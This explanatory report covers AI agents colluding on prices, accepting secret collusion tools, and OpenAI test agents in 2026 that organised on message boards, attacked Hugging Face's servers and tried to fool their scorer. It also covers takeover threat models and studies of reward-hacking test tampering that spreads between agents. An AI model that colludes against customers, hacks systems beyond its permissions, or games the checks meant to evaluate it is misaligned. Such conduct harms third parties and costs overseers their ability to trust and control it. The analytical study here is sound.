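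On balance, the high prices in these simulations are well established, but the claim that punishment makes them stable is not. Customers pay the same whether or not punishment sustains the prices. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) defines collusion by the harm to a third party, much as this report does, so even spurious collusion, which involves no punishment, counts. The distinction matters more for how long the prices last and for remedies, since a regulator cannot remove punishments that don't exist. Replacing one of the programs would disrupt either kind of collusion for a while. When Calvano and colleagues matched sellers with new partners and let them go on learning, the index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, then partly recovered over tens of thousands of rounds.

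### German petrol stations

Evidence from real markets is scarce because firms rarely disclose what software sets their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They did not know which stations had adopted it, so they looked for sudden, lasting changes in behaviour typical of automated pricing. Most of these changes occurred around 2017.

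Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't, and a station might adopt it just when its margins were about to rise anyway. To reduce these problems, Assad and colleagues used decisions at the brands' headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations. They found that margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with local competitors. In places with exactly two stations, they found an increase only when both had adopted the software.

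Weaker competition explains this pattern better than improved pricing alone. If the software had simply set better prices, stations with no competitors would also have benefited, as would stations whose only rival still set prices by hand. According to *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, the rise was gradual and took a couple of years. That pace is equally consistent with programs that learn slowly and with human collusion, which can take about as long to develop.

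The study cannot show what the programs had learned, or whether they were learning at all. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a shorter article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, raise the possibility of hub-and-spoke coordination, in which competitors coordinate through a shared software supplier. Two stations using the same supplier's product might raise prices together because of how the supplier designed it. They therefore say only that adoption "may have softened competition". The field evidence makes harm to customers more plausible outside simulations, but it gives little support to any particular explanation of how that harm arises.

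### Language models as sellers

Q-learning needs hundreds of thousands of rounds, and few firms would tolerate random prices for that long. A language model can set prices straight away. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) ran two GPT-4 sellers for 300 rounds in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, with no additional training. In each round, a seller saw up to 100 rounds of past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. Its instructions were to maximise its own long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the competitor was a program.

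Prices rose well above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small differences in the sellers' instructions. One version told the seller to avoid actions "which undermine profitability". Another encouraged riskier experiments and included the words "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". In 21 runs of each version, the profit-focused wording led to clearly higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level, while the wording that mentioned undercutting led to an average profit of 28.6, an index of about 0.55. Both versions set the same overall goal, and sellers given the profit-focused wording also answered, when asked, that lower prices attract customers.

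A similar change had an even larger effect in auctions. Bidders who were reminded that low bids mean lower payments earned an average profit of 11.5 per cent of the item's value, compared with 0.6 per cent for those reminded that high bids win more often.

The sellers may have kept prices high partly to avoid a price war. Some of their notes warned against starting one, and these warnings were more common under the profit-focused wording. To test whether the notes affected behaviour, Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in the runs, replaced a seller's plan with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting, and had the seller set its price again. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised prices by about 5 per cent of the monopoly mark-up, and sentences about undercutting lowered them by about the same amount. The replacement also erased the seller's other notes,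 but that cannot explain why the two kinds of sentence had opposite effects.

Still, fear of price wars is probably only part of the explanation. Only 239 of more than 88,000 sentences in the plans mentioned one. Retaliation was also mild. If a rival's price was 0.10 lower in one round, a seller with the profit-focused wording charged about 0.01 less in the next, and a seller with the other wording hardly reacted. Fish and colleagues also added an instruction to prefer earlier profits, which in theory should make future punishment less of a deterrent and so lower prices, but the average price stayed at 1.69 and the plans mentioned price wars more often. The models kept prices high, but the dispute about genuine collusion extends to them because these results do not establish that a seller would have lost by undercutting.

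In February 2026, the researchers repeated the profit-focused condition with the newer GPT-5.2. The average profit was 27.19, which gives the index of 0.43 calculated earlier. GPT-5.2 was less collusive than GPT-4 had been with the same wording, but still far from competitive.

### Rewriting a prompt that both sellers share

People wrote the instructions in those experiments. Developers increasingly use a language model to repeatedly improve an agent's prompt based on results, and *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) examines how this affects prices.

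Two sellers running on GPT-5.2 competed for 30 rounds in each of four simulated markets. Each had instructions to maximise its own user's profit and could see the other's prices, but not its costs, sales or profits. After the four markets, an optimiser, also a language model, read both sellers' complete records and notes and revised a block of strategic advice that both would receive in the next round of optimisation. It did this three times. Tian barred the optimiser from naming specific prices and from using the prompt to pass secrets. No weights changed, so the sellers were prompted rather than trained, and nobody invited them to collude.

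Each seller was instructed to serve only itself, but the optimiser had to find general strategies that would raise aggregate profit, and it gave both sellers the same text. This arrangement is much closer to a team reward than to the separate rewards in Calvano's experiment.

The sellers' total profit did not change significantly over the three revisions, but they earned it more steadily and evenly. At the start, prices fluctuated considerably and only the sellers' combined profit resembled collusion. By the third revision, prices were more stable and each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly benchmark (p = 0.03). Similar behaviour appeared in four new markets with different demand.

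The optimiser's rewritten prompts advised sellers to consider their price relative to the competitor's, to avoid charging exactly the same, and to lower their price quickly if raising it lost too many customers. The second version recommended following a competitor's price upwards while keeping a steady gap. The prompts don't mention an agreement, but two sellers that both follow this advice can raise their prices together.

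The evidence for collusion is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Prices were already above the competitive level before optimisation began, and total profit did not rise significantly afterwards, so there is no sign that the sellers took more from customers. The final prompt also recommends pricing below the market leader, which sounds more like ordinary competition, and two sellers cannot both do it. A useful comparison would give each seller its own optimiser that maximises only that seller's profit. If prices became just as stable, the shared prompt and the joint goal would not be responsible for the stability.

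### Agents invited to collude

In the experiments described so far, any collusion had to arise from pricing decisions. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) instead offered agents the means to collude and recorded whether they took it. The agents played one of two four-player games, either *Liar's Bar*, a card game of bluffing and challenging bluffs, or a text version of Cleanup, the game of apples and a polluted river from the experiments on team rewards.

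An agent could accept either a private message channel or a stream of secret strategic hints. The standard offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed. The researchers did not train the models, so the study measures how existing models respond to an invitation to collude, not whether competition leads them to invent collusion on their own.

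Ten of the twelve models accepted both the private channel and the hints at least 98 per cent of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused. When the offer described the same private tools in neutral language, Qwen accepted the channel in 58 per cent of cases and the hints in 90 per cent, while Claude accepted the channel in every case and the hints in 49 per cent. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, were similarly sensitive to wording. When the offer raised ethical concerns, acceptance among the larger models fell to at most 3 per cent for the private channel and 16 per cent for the hints.

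Some agents may have regarded the tool as a legitimate part of the game, since the standard offer was attributed to the game's designer. Removing that attribution cut GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel from 100 to 52 per cent, but most models that had accepted before still did so almost every time. Instructions to win also mattered for some models. Without them, GPT-4.1 accepted the hints in only 14 per cent of cases, while all eight open-weight models answered as before.

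Acceptance did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 usually chose Claude as their partner for the secret hints. Because Claude refused, only 3 per cent of GPT-4.1's offers and 5 per cent of DeepSeek-R1's led to a working alliance. A single type of agent that refuses can prevent much collusion if other agents prefer it as a partner.

Zeng and Rudzicz studied the effects on play in only four small models. In *Liar's Bar*, agents with a private channel cut their challenges from 98 to 31 per cent of opportunities, and their average score rose from about 10 to 32 points per game. Roughly three-quarters of their messages contained a promise not to challenge the partner, and a slightly larger share revealed the sender's cards. The agents wrote these pacts themselves, whereas the hints explicitly told partners not to challenge each other, so collusion with hints partly reflects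 obedience. In Cleanup, players outside the alliance nearly stopped earning once either tool was active.

### Customers have no part in the reward

The pricing programs trained by Calvano and colleagues had no team reward and no shared weights, yet both sellers earned more than they would have under competition. The extra profit came from customers, who paid higher prices. A seller's reward is its price minus its cost, multiplied by the quantity it sells, so a customer's loss affects the reward only if the customer buys less or goes elsewhere. Customers have little reason to switch to the other seller when it has raised its price too.

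The reward in Calvano's market omits customers' losses from higher prices. Under the market's demand formula, about 94 of 100 potential customers buy from one of the sellers at the competitive price, and 73 do at the monopoly price. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price raises the sellers' joint profit by 22.9 and lowers consumer surplus, the standard measure of how much customers gain from being able to buy, by 38.8. Customers lose more than the sellers gain, but each program's update includes only its own seller's share of the added profit.

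Selection among pricing programs can still favour competition, depending on what it compares. Fish and colleagues also ran markets in which one seller had the profit-focused prompt and the other had the prompt that mentioned undercutting. The undercutting seller earned more, yet two profit-focused sellers together earned more than two undercutting ones. As in the groups of eight and two cooperators, the less cooperative seller does better within a market, but the more cooperative pair does better when markets are compared. A process that keeps the more profitable seller in each mixed market would spread the undercutting prompt, which would benefit customers. A software supplier that serves both sellers and keeps whichever version earns its clients the most in total would spread the profit-focused prompt.

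## The OpenAI agents that organised themselves on message boards in 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing helped one another without gaining anything themselves, unlike pricing programs that keep prices high, which earn each seller more. Some agents gave up what they believed was their last chance to pass a test. They were not rivals, since OpenAI graded each agent separately and had not trained them against each other, so the case can't show that competition leads to cooperation. It does show what large numbers of agents did when they unexpectedly found they could communicate.

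Most of what we know about these agents comes from two reports published in August 2026. One is OpenAI's technical account, based on its own records. The other is by Wijk and colleagues, two of them from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They delegated much of the reading to AI agents, and warn that these AI analysts made mistakes and may have made the activity look better coordinated than it was.

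### From notes in May to an attack in July

The earliest message OpenAI describes dates from 12 May, during a training run. An agent needed a protein database file it could not reach. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file, and left a note in a store of software packages that many separate runs could use: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other agents found such notes and began to leave their own. OpenAI had provided the store only for installing software, but the store gradually became a message board.

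An internal OpenAI team noticed some message-board activity around 26 May. On 27 June, responders traced suspicious traffic to agents using the store to communicate, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. Heavy use brought the store down on 4 July, and OpenAI erased the messages when it set up a new store. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not yet know how significant the board was.

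Tests resumed on 7 July with a benchmark called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent receives a program with a specified security flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some for several days, and intended each to work alone. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents in the attack that followed were runs of a single research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

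The agents' largest projects rested on a mistaken belief about how they would be scored. Within hours, they had found a way to work out the flag for any task without solving it. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag and fail any agent that had taken a shortcut. Hundreds of them therefore set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. In a later statement quoted by the newsletter EHO Musings, OpenAI called this "a failed metagame" and said the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score".

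The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, grew out of these projects. On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for the site and shared them on the board. After a further discovery the next morning, hundreds of agents stopped their other work to join the attack, and about 700 took part in total. They ran code on 41 of the company's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories. A large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

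Accounts differ on why the agents joined. *Deviant Machines* (2026) recounts that Hugging Face concluded they were looking for answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues found that they mostly wanted to know more about the scorer. Wijk's team had an AI analyst label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Each agent could have several reasons. The analyst found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning a favour. The team did not have time to check the labels carefully, but the results suggest that most agents joined because they expected to learn something useful for their own task.

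### Coordinators, vetoes and quarrels

About ten hours after the board began, an agent joined with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it notes and let it take over the research. Wijk and colleagues call the newcomer PHASEONE[big], because OpenAI redacted part of the name it had chosen. It became a leading coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those posted while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had received work that originated with PHASEONE[big].

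OpenAI had given no agent authority over another, so the agents developed rules as they went. An agent could become the owner of a shared file or job, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to object to a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy, but the team's rules allowed only the owner to restore it. The teammate looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar situation, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. In another case, an agent asked the board whether to email a real researcher for access to a dataset. A second agent vetoed the email as unwanted contact, and the first complied, even though the agents on the board were already hacking other systems.

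The rules did not always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan and took their silence as consent. Another found that someone had changed shared files despite its HOLD, and concluded that whoever did it was reckless or malicious. On 13 July an agent posted under another's name by mistake and set off an action that nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, which let readers confirm that a message came from the holder of a particular key. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had published keys and agents had posted 429 signed messages to the board. One agent seems to have acted on a signature without checking it.

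Most messages were less formal. By a rough automated count, agents shared information or ideas in about 37,000 messages, asked questions or made requests in 19,000, and coordinated work in fewer than 4,000. Explicit trades were rare. Wijk and colleagues did not notice any free-riding, such as agents working only on their own tasks while urging others to work on general ones.

Some agents refused to take part in the attack, including one quoted in *Deviant Machines* that called it "clearly unethical". But many that recognised it as out of bounds joined anyway, and one said it did so because its task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

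### Agents that risked their own runs

Some of the research required experiments that could ruin the run of the agent carrying them out. For example, the scorer started only after an agent had submitted its answer and could no longer observe anything. Agent 49903 proposed leaving something behind that would report to the board what the scorer did. An agent that tried this might fail its task if the thing malfunctioned, and any report would come too late to help that agent. PHASEONE[big] later appointed recruiters for such experiments, who looked for agents with little budget left.

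Some experiments produced useful information. One volunteer, with technical help from at least half a dozen other agents, sent back the beginning of the command that started the scorer, and later agents used this to plan more precise tests. Other experiments produced only a warning. In one, an agent with little budget left agreed to try something that might permanently crash its run and promised to report back, but it never did. Within ten minutes, other agents had concluded that the crash was permanent and told everyone not to repeat the test.

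Some volunteers needed persuading. KAM1196A had promised to take part in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. Like many others, it believed that its run was "poisoned", the agents' word for a run in which the agent had already seen the flag through a shortcut that the scorer would detect. A teammate pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that a poisoned agent had no score to lose and that the result would save hundreds of others. KAM1196A was reluctant to throw away its remaining budget, but reasoned that "continuity and fairness says go" and that its earlier mistake had made its run less valuable. It appears to have agreed, although the investigators could not confirm that it took part.

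An agent called EARLY[big] had more to give up because it still had a very large budget. It considered whether ending its run now would forfeit its chance of passing. After other agents urged it to go ahead, it concluded, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." The investigators found this case late and do not know how the experiment turned out.

Agent 49903, which had proposed the idea, decided not to take the risk itself. Shortly before submitting, it estimated that its experiment had perhaps a 20 per cent chance or more of making it fail and less than a 5 per cent chance of helping, and it removed what it had set up. These figures seem to compare the risk and benefit to its own run, so we can infer little from them about how much it cared about the other agents.

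### What the volunteers stood to lose

Suppose an experiment would end an agent's run but raise the chance of passing by e for each of N other agents. If the agent would otherwise pass with probability s, it loses c = s expected passes and the others gain b = N × e. With N = 300 and e = 0.001, the others gain 0.3 expected passes, whichever agent runs the experiment. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of passing would lose 0.5, which is more than the others gain, but an agent with a 2 per cent chance would lose only 0.02, a fifteenth of their gain. These figures are invented, but they show why recruiters approached agents that had nearly run out of budget or thought their score already lost.

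Individual reward discourages an agent from making even a small sacrifice to help others if nobody helps it in return. The prospect of future cooperation couldn't give the agent a reason to help either, because nobody could return the help after its run had ended.

The volunteers also misjudged how much they stood to lose. Since the scorer checked only the flag, an agent that believed itself poisoned could have passed by submitting the flag it had, so its s was probably close to 1. The message to KAM1196A even seems to have asked it to finish with a deliberately wrong answer. Such experiments could greatly lower the volunteers' scores, and they did not improve the group's, because the check they were meant to get past did not exist.

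The sacrifices are therefore evidence of how the agents weighed gains and losses as they understood them, but not evidence that such help raises anyone's reward. They also show that a shared mistake can make agents easier to recruit, because an agent that believes it has nothing left to lose is more willing to help.

We don't know how common the sacrifices were. Wijk and colleagues describe a number of cases but don't say how many agents refused, and AI analysts picked out many of the examples. There is indirect evidence that agents were lost in a separate set of risky experiments on the evening of 9 July. Seven agents ceased running in the five minutes before an agent warned the others to stop the experiments, while no other five-minute interval in the surrounding 16 hours had more than four. The investigators did not confirm that the experiments were responsible.

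### Why impossible tasks mattered

OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22 per cent) have never been solved by any model. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Unlike an agent with a solvable task, an agent with an impossible one has no work of its own to do and no score to protect. ExploitGym gave impossible tasks to many agents at once. They all needed a way to pass without a proper solution, so anything one of them discovered could help the rest. The impossible tasks therefore lowered the cost, c, and raised the benefit, b, that the agents expected.

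*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce the incident, suggests that agents' need for help mattered more than their willingness to give it, at least at the beginning. A single configuration line listing a shared message board was enough for agents to start using it, and those that could not finish their task asked there for help. But none of the 233 agents that held a key opened the board, so none passed one on. The replication therefore reproduced the requests that began the July incident but not the help that followed.

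### How training may have taught the habit

OpenAI trains its leading models to work together through a collaboration tool that lets an agent start a few subagents, divide a task among them and exchange messages. After the incident, OpenAI reviewed earlier training and found that agents had in rare cases improvised other channels when the tool was switched off. Often an agent first left a note as a memory aid or to test some system. Another agent then found the note, inferred that others were present, and used the same place to contact them. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) relates this behaviour to stigmergy, or coordination through traces left in a shared medium, which biologists first described in termites building their nests.

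According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the use of such channels. OpenAI illustrates the messages with an invented example in which an agent gives the answer to question 12 and asks for the answer to question 19. If posting such a message brought an agent a missing answer and a higher reward, training would reinforce the posting. Individual rewards can reinforce help that takes little effort when the agents that give help also tend to receive it, as they would here because the message combines an offer with a request. OpenAI does not make this argument, but agents with separate grades could have learned to exchange information in this way.

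According to OpenAI, the behaviour began because agents had learned that working with others was beneficial when they had the collaboration tool, and they carried the habit over to situations where they did not have it. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have, rose sharply.

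The research model had also trained while agents were using the first board. OpenAI erased that board's messages in July, but the model's weights may have retained the habit of looking for such places. This would help explain why agents were communicating again the day after tests resumed, even though the founder of the main board apparently knew of no earlier one.

There is fairly good evidence that training strengthened the behaviour, but the evidence that the collaboration tool was its source is weaker, because OpenAI inferred this from past records and no independent group has confirmed it. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, which was outside the agreed scope. They mention only one researcher's observation that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases.

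Another reproduction offers some support. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026) added a sentence to its agents' instructions saying that they had been trained to collaborate effectively with other agents when helpful. The agents then asked others for help much more often. The paper rightly calls this evidence crude, because telling a model it has been trained is quite different from training it. A better test would train one version of a model with the collaboration tool and another without it, then compare them in an environment where both could discover a shared store.

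### The wiki agents

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (reported in Willison 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*). They had found OpenAI's agents leaving messages on a small public wiki for German-speaking software developers. OpenAI acknowledged the incident. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that independent researchers soon identified at least 12 more websites the agents had reached.

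De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026) report in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* that each agent had to answer a series of five or six timed questions that required figures from public statistics websites. Many runs received the same series but reached each question at different times. An agent that had reached the fourth question would write down the question and its answer so that a run still on the second could prepare. Between 24 May and 22 June, the wiki and a few others like it received about 15,000 edits.

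Agents lost very little by helping, because the test made them wait between questions, typically for ten to ninety minutes, which gave them time to write notes. An agent got nothing back from those behind it, but it could benefit from notes left by agents further ahead. This sharing can continue even if no agent ever helps the one that helped it, as long as enough of the agents that read notes also write them.

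De Marzo and colleagues found that agents settled on shared habits by copying. An agent's chance of choosing a page, part of a username or a wording roughly matched that option's share of what was visible at the time. A page with a fifth of the recent edits, for instance, attracted about a fifth of the agents choosing where to write. In a simulation where agents either created a page or picked one at random from the last 100 edits, 2.8 per cent of pages attracted at least 20 agents, compared with 3.1 per cent on the real wiki. A population can therefore look well organised without any agent having planned it. Copying does not explain why the agents gave away their answers.

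The wiki's records show which pages an agent could have seen, but not whether it absorbed what was on them. Lütje (2026), in *The Mechanics of a Swarm*, examined the wiki's server log and withdrew an earlier claim that one set of conventions had spread from page to page. Agents that adopted a convention had requested pages containing it somewhat more often than agents that did not (40.2 per cent against 31.7 per cent), but copies of one model might write alike without having read each other's work. This objection is weaker for terms that the agents coined on the wiki, because De Marzo and colleagues found that newcomers nearly always took these terms from the page in front of them.

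It is also unclear whether the exchange helped anyone. Lütje compared 510 groups of runs whose progress left some trace and found no reliable link between how much they coordinated and how far they got. This comparison could have missed a benefit, because the record does not show whether the answers were correct and very few agents can be shown to have received an answer in advance. But the wiki and the July board both suggest that agents will keep cooperating without clear evidence that it improves their scores.

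### Which explanations fit

Competition between the agents explains little about why they organised themselves, because no agent's score depended on another's. They also had no rival team, and the closest thing to a common opponent was the scorer.

Repeated encounters are a better explanation for the everyday exchanges. On the July board, agents had stable names, could look up old messages and often dealt with the same partners for days. An agent could answer a question with little effort and might get an answer in return later. But explicit trades were rare, and repeated encounters can't explain why agents that were about to stop still volunteered.

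Shared weights probably made cooperation easier. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents immediately understood very short messages that seemed to lack essential context, perhaps because the agents were runs of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. But sharing weights does not by itself mean that an agent is rewarded for sacrifice. An agent might still help a copy if it expected the copy to make the same choice, but in the reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote, the volunteers mention fairness, their peers and the collective instead.

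Recruiters may also have succeeded partly because developers train models to follow instructions, and the requests agents received on the board looked much like instructions. KAM1196A at first reasoned, "We should obey collective." Wijk and colleagues also think that some agents may have taken assignments from other agents as instructions.

The agents most plausibly helped others to their own disadvantage because training had given them habits of collaborating or obeying, which can lead an agent to help even when it gains nothing at the time. The agents' own needs can explain most of their other behaviour, including why they looked for other agents, asked questions and joined an attack that might reveal something about the scorer. None of this establishes that the board had a goal of its own.

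### Cotra's interpretation and the replies

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, sees the July incident as a serious warning. Cotra personally thinks it went more than half the way from the known cases of reward hacking six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In those earlier cases, single agents gained reward in ways their designers had not intended, for example by editing the tests they had to pass. In the takeover scenario Cotra has in mind, agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company, then draw in later, more capable models, and slowly gain control as the company hands over more of its work. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months. The newsletter Import AI (2026) raises a related concern, that channels agents build for themselves could make it easier for them to form groups and develop misaligned goals.

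Others reply that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating and deceiving the scorer helped them do so. EHO Musings blames the design of the test, which gave agents impossible tasks and no acceptable way to give up. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a combination of impossible tasks, great persistence and messages from peers.

The simpler reading explains much of the agents' behaviour. Nearly all the agents in the sample sought information about the scorer, and when they tried to conceal their actions, they were almost always trying to deceive the automated scorer, hardly ever people. Cotra also accepts that they made little effort to hide from humans. A takeover would require them to hide for a long time, and Wijk and colleagues did not assess whether the agents would have done anything more harmful in other circumstances. Placing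 the incident "more than half the way" therefore relies on a judgement about future models for which the transcripts don't provide enough evidence.

But an agent that ends its own run to inform others is no longer pursuing only its own task. Some volunteers said that the information would not help them, and one described its contribution as altruistic. The simpler reading holds only if these agents had nothing left to pursue or were following what they took to be instructions. That is possible, since none of the volunteers whose reasoning Wijk and colleagues quote knowingly gave up a run it expected to pass. However, at least one accepted some risk for the others' benefit while it still hoped to succeed. A clearer test would be to ask agents with solvable tasks and plenty of budget to give up their runs for strangers. If many agreed, the simpler reading would be hard to defend.

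## How habits spread, and how coordination fails, among many agents

Selection can build on a habit only if the habit outlasts the agent that started it. On OpenAI's message boards, runs ended within hours or days, but new agents adopted page names and rules that earlier agents had left.

A habit can pass between agents in three ways. Training can build it into a model's weights, so every later run starts with it. Agents can write it into files or messages that others read, possibly long after the writer has stopped running. Or an agent can imitate what it sees others do during a task, in which case the habit may disappear when the task ends.

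One habit can spread by all three routes. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small open-weight models to write programs and rewarded any program that passed an automated test. The models had read synthetic documents about how the testing software worked. They learned to tamper with that software, for example by adding a configuration file that made failed tests show up as passed.

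The researchers then showed some of these programs to models that had not had this training, and described the programs as a teammate's work on other problems. After seeing ten examples, Claude Opus 4.7 tampered with the test in 85 per cent of its submissions and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 per cent, while GPT-5.5 and most of the open-weight models hardly ever did. The tampering also spread through a shared memory of past work and written plans that one agent gave another.

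### A cheat in the shared record

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied imitation separately by keeping every model's weights fixed. Vaid recorded the design and predictions for each of the study's 17 experiments in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it played. Five of the six commercial models came from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, but four-fifths of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

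Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer. Correct code failed that test, so an agent could pass only by writing code to game it. The instructions forbade this and told agents to stop and explain why if they could not complete the task.

When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled as accepted or rejected by the automatic check. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work. But teammates may have cheated because they faced the same problem, rather than because they saw a cheat. Vaid therefore planted records containing a real agent's cheat and changed one feature at a time. The table combines results from three experiments with GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences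 between its rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| **Empty record** | 6% |
| **Only a statement that code passing the visible tests is accepted** | 44% |
| **A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected** | 34% |
| **A cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed** | 68% |
| **An accepted cheat** | 96% |

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. The AI reviewer, which read the code, approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. When the rejection came from an automatic label, most agents cheated anyway.

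Agents can still learn from a rejected cheat how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. But knowing a method doesn't seem to be enough. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from raised cheating only from 4 to 12 out of 60. The statement about acceptance had a larger effect even though it contained no method, which supports Vaid's view that agents treated acceptance as permission.

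Warnings from honest agents worked better, as long as the system had not already accepted the cheat. With one unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody posted a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Not every model followed its teammates. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, while all the OpenAI models cheated more after seeing one. This is nearly the reverse of what Hu and colleagues found with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The two studies used different cheats and model versions, so together they don't show that one company's models resist imitation better than another's.

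Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest code. When the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. When they posted warnings, cheating was at 12 per cent by that later round.

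Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for the rest. Only the planted cheater's six neighbours were randomly assigned a cheating neighbour, so other differences between agents' surroundings may explain part of this gap. The planted records are better evidence that seeing a cheat causes cheating.

### How long a habit lasts

Imitation alone faded quickly. Vaid gave agents a second problem and an empty record in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat in their first record, 70 per cent cheated on the new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem.

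A habit can spread further through written messages that include an instruction to pass it on. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested such ideas on agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history after each meeting, keeping only their files. Some ideas survived through ten successive agents. Because the researchers had used an evolutionary algorithm to find messages that spread well, the experiment shows what is possible but provides little evidence of how often such ideas arise by themselves. Harmful ideas spread less readily than harmless ones, and a short warning in an agent's instructions stopped nearly all of them.

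Many ideas also changed as agents passed them on. A message about dependence on American technology turned into a note about the Linux systems the agents ran on. In the Price equation, such changes count as imperfect copying. Selection can favour messages that spread well, but it cannot steadily build on their content if each agent rewrites it. The messages that lasted best often included instructions to copy them word for word.

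### When a cheat multiplies

Hu and colleagues worked out when a rare cheat will become more common as agents learn from one another's programs. Suppose a share x of the passing programs are cheats, and each agent sees k of them. If x is small, the chance that one of the k is a cheat is about kx. Let a be the chance that an agent that has seen one cheat writes a successful cheat of its own, and u the chance that an agent that has seen none writes a program that passes. Then

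next share of cheats ≈ (k × a ÷ u) × x

and cheating spreads if k × a ÷ u is greater than 1. Suppose agents see five programs and copy a cheat 10 per cent of the time. If they solve 80 per cent of problems honestly, the factor is 0.625 and cheating dies out. If they solve only 40 per cent, it is 1.25, so the share of cheats grows by a quarter at each step. The formula assumes that no agent cheats without having seen a cheat, which was not true of Vaid's agents.

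The researchers tested this with chains of agents. The first agent learned from the model trained to tamper, and each later agent learned from the previous agent's passing programs. Over the full set of problems, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats. On problems that a model solved at most half the time, cheating persisted in several chains and grew in some chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, which justified the tampering more and more persuasively in their code comments.

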